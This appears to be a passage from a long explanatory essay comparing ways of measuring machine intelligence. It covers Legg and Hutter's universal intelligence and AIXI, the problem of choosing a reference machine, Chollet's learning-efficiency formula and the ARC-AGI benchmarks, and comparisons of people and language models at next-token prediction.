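Hutter had already designed a theoretical agent, called AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts by assigning every computable environment a probability of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments more consistent with the observation become more likely and those that ruled it out drop to zero. It then compares every possible course of action, finds the one with the highest expected reward averaged over the remaining environments, and takes the next step of it.

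This average also defines universal intelligence, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not evidence that the measure is good.

AIXI can still do badly in particular environments. Suppose there are only two. In one, which takes 3 bits to describe, the left door leads to a reward of 1 and the right door to nothing. In the other, which takes 5 bits, the doors are reversed. AIXI opens the left door because the first environment has a weight of 1/8 and the second only 1/32, so it gets nothing if it is in the second. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher weighted average reward than AIXI, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

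Legg and Hutter accept such failures. In one of their examples, a questioner gives a player $10 each time the player says "yes". After a dozen rounds, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, even though the questioner will shoot the player for saying it in round 13.

AIXI is a theoretical limit that nobody can build, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes both inventors of the measure, place AIXI at the far end of a continuum that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence, though they say they do not use the score literally. They also note that AIXI is a learning algorithm. It should therefore be compared with the whole method of building and training a language model. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

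### The choice returns as a programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Researchers call this language the *reference machine*, because in the theory it is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of a machine like Lisp, a language built around lists. Environments that are easy to describe with lists then have short programs and therefore high weights. With a machine like Prolog, a language built around logical rules, environments with a logical structure get more weight.

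The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters when comparing the lengths of programs millions of bits long, but it matters a lot in the formula for universal intelligence, where program length is an exponent. Adding just 10 bits to an environment's program divides its weight by 1,024.

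The three environments above show how much this can matter. From the machine in that example, A, we can define another machine, B. If a program is the single digit 0, B plays chess. If a program begins with 1, B runs the rest of it on A. B can therefore do everything that A can, using programs that are one bit longer.

| Environment | Length on A | Length on B | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 5 bits | 6 bits | 1/64 |
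| Slide | 7 bits | 8 bits | 1/256 |
| Chess | 20 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 |

On B the generalist scores 0.0091 and the specialist 0.5002, so the specialist now leads by a factor of about 55, although both agents behave exactly as before. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

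### How far the ranking can move

Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Jan Leike showed how bad the problem can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They describe their results as "entirely negative" and state them for *universal priors*, the weightings that reference machines produce.

One result shows that AIXI can score near the bottom if the weighting is chosen to work against it. For an AIXI built on any machine, there is an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the weighting gives this environment 99% of the total, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

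In another result, Leike and Hutter keep the test unchanged but give AIXI a bad prior. They start from any computable policy, meaning a rule for acting that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". They then give a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives 0 reward forever once it deviates. They call this the *dogmatic prior*. With this prior, AIXI follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it, because deviating seems too dangerous, so it never finds out that the danger isn't real. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, this AIXI gets a third of the digits right, while guessing at random would get half. By choosing a bad enough policy, they can bring AIXI's score as close as they like to the lowest possible.

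The same trick can make any computable policy look brilliant. For every such policy there is a weighting on which it comes as close as one likes to the highest score that any agent can get, so even "do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy. (The highest score on that weighting need not be close to 1.)

The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. A system that only predicts, using the same starting probabilities, sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so its mistakes correct a bad prior. AIXI's actions affect what it sees, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct it. For any computable sequence of digits, changing the machine changes the bound on the predictor's errors only by a constant, though that constant can be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies systems that learn to approximate this ideal predictor. If two machines' program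 lengths differ by up to c bits, the system's approximation error can be multiplied in the paper's guarantee by around 4<sup>c</sup>, which is about a million for 10 bits.

### Why dominance doesn't help

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This comparison needs no weights, but it can't rank agents across the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy in that class, including doing nothing and acting at random, is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it.

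The proof constructs a "buddy" environment for each policy. Suppose a second policy seems to dominate the first. At some point the two must act differently. The buddy environment reproduces the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the first policy does and 0 forever to any other. The second policy does worse there, so it does not dominate the first.

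GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, but not once every computable goal counts, because E also contains an environment that rewards one particular answer that GPT-4 would give and GPT-5 would not. Such an environment is contrived and would get very little weight under most machines, but it is enough to prevent dominance.

No ranking of agents by universal intelligence holds for every universal machine. If two agents' expected rewards ever differ, some environment favours the first and another favours the second, and for each of these environments there is a machine that gives it nearly all the weight. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because they only prove theorems that hold for every universal machine, but that reason doesn't apply to these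 rankings.

### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

An evaluator could give equal weight to every environment in a finite set, though not in an infinite one, and would then need no reference machine. But every agent might get the same score. In their no-free-lunch theorem for optimization, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

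In a simple case, an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to predict the third. The opening 00 is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so predicting 0 after it is no better than predicting 1. The same is true of the other three openings, so any prediction rule is right for four of the eight possible sequences.

Critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply because they do not weight environments equally. They are right, but this makes the choice of weights even more important. If all agents tie under equal weights, one agent can score higher than another only because the weights favour environments that suit it. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the measure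 and showed that the original measure needs some constraint on the machine to be unbiased.

### Can anyone find a natural machine?

Machine B is obviously rigged, since its designer wrote chess into it. We could allow only simple machines, but judging which machines are simple seems to require a language in which to describe them. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that a machine and some standard machine can each run the other with a short interpreter, but object that this only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a standard machine. The rule also might not exclude their own bad examples. A dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.01 can run the normal machine using at most 7 extra bits. For the normal machine to run the dogmatic one, the interpreter has to include a description of the favoured policy, but that description can be very short if the policy is "do nothing".

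The physicist Markus Müller tried to do without a standard machine. He looked at how easily universal machines simulate one another and searched for a stable distribution over them. Such a distribution would have shown which machines were most natural, but none exists.

More recent proposals settle for choosing the machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. People would then state their own knowledge and preferred language separately. This would make scores comparable, as agreeing on the metre does for lengths. Unlike switching from metres to feet, however, switching machines can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

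*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead studies agents that are part of a world able to carry out any computation, and uses that world as the reference machine. This is a principled choice for agents that share a world, but it provides no common scale for comparing agents in different worlds.

### A test that samples random programs

Legg and Veness built a practical version of the measure. For environments, they used randomly generated programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Each extra bit in a program halves its chance of being drawn, so a plain average over the sample already gives short programs more weight, as the measure requires. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

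In most tests, each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected. The random agent scored lowest, and an agent that tracks the average reward of each action scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions bring the most reward in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order.

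The order also stayed the same after small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5. Legg and Veness took this as a hopeful sign but acknowledged that BF was the only language they had tried. The agents were also easy to rank, since several were refinements of simpler ones on the list. A harder test would compare agents with opposite strengths, using languages that favour different agents.

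### Counting fewer environments

Legg and Veness thought a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as it is in life. Genewein and colleagues mention the related option of limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest", but note that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Such a limit would also require someone to say what interests people, the kind of judgement the measure was meant to avoid.

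Others have proposed narrower classes. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests using games and, to make the measure computable, replacing K with the Speed Prior, which also penalizes long running times. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a finite list of weighted tasks. This gives the measure the same structure as an ordinary benchmark, with the evaluator openly choosing the goals again.

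The choice of environments can have surprising effects. Legg and Veness describe a test in which other researchers used small environments with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. People did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people. People would presumably have done far better than Q-learning on a test that included conversation or cooking.

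### A language model as the reference machine

The most developed recent proposal, Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), uses human culture as the standard. Its reference machine is a language model, and the programs are ordinary prompts. A prompt takes few bits to encode if the model assigns its wording a high probability. On such a machine, "the kings and queens of England" is a short program for the sequence "William I, William II, Henry I", whereas a bare Turing machine would need the whole list.

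In the test, an AI system must give the next five terms of a sequence. The difficulty of a question is the size in bits of the smallest prompt found that lets the reference machine continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it uses to do so. Including this running time avoids the incomputability of K. A system's ability is the difficulty, in bits, at which its success rate falls to half, so the test does not need a weighted sum of scores. However, it measures only how well a system continues sequences and leaves out exploring and acting.

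Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 over 51 questions, so the scale predicted quite well which questions the models would fail. When he repeated the analysis with two other small reference models, two much weaker systems ranked lowest each time, but the order of some others changed. With Qwen3-14B, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell to a third at a difficulty of 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94. With Phi-4-reasoning, the figures were 97 and 125, which reverses their order. The Phi-4-reasoning analysis used only 38 questions, so chance and the different selection of questions may explain part of the change.

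Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that his questions are in English and lean towards Western culture, and suggests that researchers could substitute other languages and reference models. A list of Ming emperors would probably take fewer bits to encode with a model trained mostly on Chinese texts than with one trained mostly on English texts, so the same question would count as easier with the first model.

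## Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI tests: speed of learning new skills

Universal intelligence measures a system's success regardless of how the system acquired the ability. AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. His measure compares what a system can do with how much information it needed to learn to do it. He also built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test the idea, and they are now in their third version. On each version, the best AI systems' scores have risen from almost zero to above 95%.

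### How developers can buy skill

Chollet distrusts scores on fixed tasks because built-in knowledge and extra training data can both raise a system's score without making it better at new tasks. For example, if an engineer works out how to answer a certain kind of IQ question and writes a program that applies her method, the program's score reflects her intelligence.

Chollet's example of skill gained from data is a program that stores every situation it has seen, along with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game, because every new position would closely resemble a stored one. But training would not improve its ability to generalize.

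OpenAI Five, a real system that played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Inferring intelligence from skill is safer with people than with machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Chollet thinks observers wrongly extend this inference to machines. AI researchers have long complained that whenever a computer masters something, critics decide it didn't require thinking after all. Chollet thinks the critics are partly right, because the researchers who built the program did much of the thinking.

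### The formula

In Chollet's set-up, a system practises a task and then produces a finished program for it. Evaluators run that program on new situations, and its average score is the system's skill at the task. The system's intelligence is

I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω · θ · Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> · GD / (P + E) ]

where:

- T is a task, and the average covers every task in a chosen *scope*.
- ω is the value that the evaluator places on skill at the task.
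- θ is the skill. In one version of the formula it is a pass mark, and in another it is the highest skill the system can reach.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and p<sub>C</sub> is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that lead to the required skill, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets less credit.
- GD is the *generalization difficulty*, the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest perfect answer to the practice problems supplies.
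- P stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system had before practice.
- E is *experience*, the relevant new information that the system received during practice.

The "solution" here is the shortest program that achieves the required skill. GD, P and E are fractions of its length, calculated using Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter also use.

Generalization difficulty is the least familiar term. A task has some generalization difficulty if the simplest rule that fits the practice data isn't good enough for the test. Suppose a system has to label points on a line as true or false, and its practice data are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails if the test point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

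Chollet's formula counts as experience only information that is relevant and new to the system, so noisy or repetitive lessons don't add to the total by themselves. But if a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in the first 10 of 100 steps while a slow learner needs all 100, the formula counts 10 steps for the fast learner and 100 for the slow one.

The formula depends on a reference machine, as universal intelligence does, but it is usually less sensitive to the choice. Ten extra bits of program length divide an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's sum by about 1,000, but they add only 1% to the length of a 1,000-bit solution in Chollet's formula. A reference machine designed to make particular solutions very short could still distort the results. Because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, nobody can calculate a real system's score.

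### A weaker player with a higher score

Suppose two systems, Veteran and Novice, learn a new board game for which the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long. Veteran's developers built in 700 bits of it. Veteran learns slowly and has to meet the same information many times, so it receives 1,300 bits of relevant information in all. Novice starts with 100 bits and receives 400. For simplicity, the game has a value of 1 and each system has only one possible curriculum. (All the numbers are invented.)

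| | Veteran | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Priors | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.9 × 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.045 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6 |

Veteran plays better, but Novice's score is about 13 times as high. Much of the gap comes from generalization difficulty, which was lower for Veteran because its developers had left it less to work out. If both systems had a generalization difficulty of 0.1, Novice would score 0.12, less than three times Veteran's score.

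Built-in knowledge therefore counts against a system twice. It increases the denominator and limits the numerator, because generalization difficulty (GD) can't be much more than the share of the solution that the system lacked at the start. A system that starts with 90% of a solution can get a GD of only about 0.1, however well it learns the rest. Penalizing built-in knowledge suits Chollet's purpose, but it makes the measure a poor guide to which system to use, since Veteran is the better choice for winning at the board game.

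### Puzzles with only a few examples

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with the formula in 2019. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. The puzzles use no words and assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and being able to count small numbers of them.

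The test gives everyone the same few examples and tries to rely on priors that everyone shares, instead of trying to calculate the formula. Differences in skill should then reflect differences in learning, but only if nobody has practised on very similar puzzles.

For four years the puzzles were hard for AI. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by trying out combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Language models did worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important step and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models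 could not.

It isn't obvious how to account for the extra computation, which added about 12 points to o3's score without giving the model any new knowledge or examples. Chollet's formula leaves computation out, though he suggests other versions could include computation, time, energy or risk. In an earlier post about o1, o3's predecessor, ARC Prize wrote that evaluators can't judge relative intelligence from outputs alone when systems can use different amounts of computation to answer.

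ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that require more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for a puzzle in version 1. The winner of that year's contest, which limits the computation programs can use, solved 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later solved 91.25%.

The ARC Prize team believes that these gains came partly from training on ARC puzzles or similar ones, whether or not developers intended this. In one verification run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoned about the colours green and magenta, although its prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. It had matched the numbers to the right colours, so its training data probably contained many ARC puzzles. Keeping test puzzles private doesn't fully prevent this, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve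 them and check the answers, then train it on the correct reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the private set is new to the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this a new form of contamination and concludes that the reasoning of the best models was still limited by what their training covered.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. A model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to work out for itself what the controls do and what counts as winning.

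The score depends on how many actions the player uses to finish each level. Thinking between actions does not affect the score. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, it scores (h/a)<sup>2</sup>. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%, and one that takes twice the baseline gets 25%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought half marks for twice the actions would be too generous.

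Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total, the second 2/15 and the last 5/15. A system can earn up to 115% on a level, which lets it make up for a weak score on another, but its total for a game can't exceed the combined weight of the levels it has finished. The paper's formula instead caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132% on a level.

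Squaring can change the ranking of systems as well as the size of the gaps between their scores. Suppose one system finishes only the first three levels, matching the human baseline on each, and another finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline.

| | Finishes three levels at the human pace | Finishes all five with twice the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared rule | 40% | 25% |
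| Unsquared rule | 40% | 50% |

Squaring puts the first system ahead, even though it never wins the game. The designers chose to give efficiency this much weight, which the definition of learning speed does not require.

### The human baseline

The designers compared the systems with members of the public in San Francisco, who got one attempt at each game. At first, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best player took. In April 2026 the designers switched to the median among people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky player could set a baseline that others could not reach.

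Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, and a system takes 60. The system scores (30/60)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%, against the second-best player and (40/60)<sup>2</sup>, or 44%, against the median. In practice, the change and the higher cap on level scores, introduced at the same time, together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

A larger problem is that people who fail a level don't count towards its baseline. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Only 2 of the 14 people who tried one public game finished it. Across the 25 public games, ARC Prize lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded.

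OpenAI raised this issue in July 2026, when its models were doing badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the official game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a lower standard, but the completion figures suggest that the estimate is about right. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical *successful* player on every level. That is a reasonable standard, but it is well above how the average person in the study performed.

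### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level.

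OpenAI then argued that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored low largely because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

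Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder quotes him as saying that settings are fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He added that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. With the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter in September 2026. In one set of adapter runs, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood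 how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. But the two harnesses rank the leading models differently. The standard-harness scores here come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
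|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads by 11 points on the standard harness, where the models have to rely on their own notes, and GPT-6.2 leads by 2 points with the adapter, which lets them keep their reasoning. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also learn slowly. The standard harness tests a narrower skill, deciding what to write down.

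### Three versions, three scales

The best published ARC-AGI score at each stage fell from 87.5% on version 1 in December 2024 to 24% on version 2 in the 2025 contest and 0.5% on version 3 in March 2026, although the systems were improving throughout. Scores on versions 1 and 2 are the share of puzzles solved. The version 3 score is a squared ratio of actions to a human baseline, on a different kind of task.

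The versions also disagree about which models are better, as these results from ARC Prize show.

| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 beats Sonnet 5.5 by almost 9 points on version 2 but trails it by about 65 on version 3. Part of the version 3 gap is probably due to the harness, since ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 before introducing the adapter. GPT-6.2 has the highest score of the four on every version.

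Scores within a single version do show progress, though version 3 scores call for some caution because both the baseline and the harness changed in 2026. Version 1 scores also supported one of Chollet's predictions. They hardly moved for years while developers made language models much larger, and jumped only when models began to reason at length about each new puzzle.

### What counts as experience?

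To apply Chollet's formula to a language model, an evaluator has to decide when learning begins. If it begins with the first test puzzle, everything the model learned from its training data counts as priors. If it begins with the first sentence of training, the same knowledge counts as experience, and the total of priors and experience may be much larger because the formula counts each repetition a slow learner needs. For example, if a model had to see the same information ten times during training to learn 300 bits of a 1,000-bit solution, that knowledge would add 0.3 to the total as priors but 3.0 as experience.

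The ARC scores count neither. On version 3, a system that trained on trillions of words and one that trained on nothing would get the same score if they used the same number of actions. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems that developers prepared specially for the test, but its official results allow any amount of general training. This is roughly how we treat people, who arrive with decades of experience and an evolved brain.

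Vakde considers version 1 still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, as long as one ignores large language models and systems that train on masses of artificial puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on only about 1,000 puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1 and 7% in version 2. GPT-6.2 solves more than twice as many puzzles in version 1, but with vastly more training. The two models are real examples of the Novice and the Veteran, and it's quite possible that Chollet's formula would rank the small model higher.

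Harnesses raise the same problem, because they can contain human knowledge about how to approach a game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this harness scored 99% on the public games without any change to the models.

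A harness can also fit some games much better than others. When the ARC Prize team tried one from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game it stayed at 0%. The team concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed them. It also expected the best harness ideas to become part of the models over time, and something like this seems to have happened. Six months after launch, GPT-6 Astra was inventing its own compact notation for the rules of each game. When it could run code, it wrote its own planning tools, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat.

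### Chosen tasks and human priors

Chollet chose to measure a human-like form of intelligence, so the ARC tests rely on knowledge that people have from birth or soon after. This includes objects, small numbers, basic geometry and the idea that some things act with a purpose. A system with a different starting point, such as one with an excellent sense of smell and no concept of an object, would do badly on the tests however fast it learned.

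Chollet points out that human learning is also specialized. People can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map. If the goal is the *longest* route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People would therefore score lower than a program of a few lines on a test made of longest-route problems.

The value of each task matters as much as the list of tasks. Suppose Veteran and Novice also learn a language, and the formula gives Veteran 0.5 for it and Novice 0.1. If the game and the language have equal value, Novice leads by 0.35 to 0.27. If the language counts double, Veteran leads by 0.52 to 0.40.

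### Is learning speed a clearer metric?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues say that a definition meant to guide AI research should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. They reject OpenAI's as impossible to assess, because it would need an ever-growing list of tests. They think measuring speed of adaptation avoids this problem. They propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't.

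They criticize Chollet too, for speaking of general intelligence while admitting that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The complaint seems to be mostly about the word "general", since he defines the scope explicitly in his formula.

Version 3 gives their main argument some support. It scores people and AI systems on games that neither has seen, using a unit that means the same for both, which is hard to do with a test of legal knowledge or translation. But ARC Prize still has to keep making new tests. It has needed three versions in seven years and plans a fourth for early 2027, because a task stops being new once developers can train on others like it.

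Speed also depends on which resource an evaluator counts. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost more. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Even with one task and one resource, learning speed can change along the learning curve, so which of two systems learns faster can depend on the score required. Suppose two systems, Sprinter and Climber, both start at 20 points. Sprinter reaches 60 after 10 hours of practice and then slows down, ending at 70 after 100 hours. Climber reaches only 30 after 10 hours but then improves steadily to 90. If the pass mark is 60, Sprinter learns faster, passing after 10 hours while Climber takes 55. If it is 80, Climber passes after 85 hours and Sprinter still hasn't passed after 100. Chollet's formula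 handles this with a threshold for sufficient skill, which he describes as subjective.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond the games. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was an artificial general intelligence, and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that tests of performance, tests modelled on human psychology and tests of learning efficiency measure three different quantities, so a high score on one needn't mean a high score on the others.

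Evidence from outside the games is mixed. When the ARC Prize team announced its 2026 results, it linked them to the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which it thought drew on the same abilities to find goals, plan, remember and explore. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had scored 97.7% and 100% on version 3.

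## Language models and people: comparing systems built for different goals

In the ARC-AGI games, people and AI systems pursue the same unfamiliar goal. Most comparisons between people and language models are less even. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a skill hardly anyone has tried to learn. By 2022, even small models were better than people at this, though they were worse at most other things. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such mixed results can support an overall ranking.

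### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). In the first and longest phase of training, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, gave people the same task. Their website showed players a random passage from a large collection of web pages. Players guessed the next token, saw the right answer and then guessed the one after that. Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses.

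The players were right 29% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help much.

The format accounted for part of the gap. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because players had struggled with fragments of words or because the restriction had removed rare names, which models know well.

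Training rewards a model for assigning good probabilities to all the candidate tokens, not just for picking the most likely one. The usual score for this is *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means that the predictor is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. People can't state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so in a second experiment they saw two candidates, one real and one generated by a small model, and chose from 11 options between 1% and 99% to say how likely each was. The researchers estimated from 1,640 answers that people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This evidence is weaker because some players found the scoring hard to understand, and a person who anticipates text well may still be bad at estimating probabilities.

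An earlier, widely cited comparison had put people ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to an extrapolation from ratings of how human various sentences sounded, rather than a measurement of people's predictions.

GPT-2 could beat people at predicting text even though people wrote much more coherently, because prediction requires weighing every possible continuation rather than finding one good one. For example, someone writing a sentence that starts "the meeting took place in" can choose any city. Knowing how often each city turns up on web pages would help them predict the next word, but it wouldn't make the sentence better.

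Models have since become even better than people at predicting the next word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes much of this advantage to memory. A model that has memorized the fact expects "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers do not. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also remember the text they are processing almost perfectly, while readers forget parts of it.

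Scientists who study reading use language models to estimate how long people will spend on each word. Until about 2022, models that predicted words better also gave better estimates. Among newer models, the better predictors give worse estimates, because they assign high probability to too many words and so underestimate how long people spend on them.

Language models are still better than people at next-token prediction, but these points limit what we can infer from that result. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models' advantage may come from stored knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

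### A small model that people preferred to a large one

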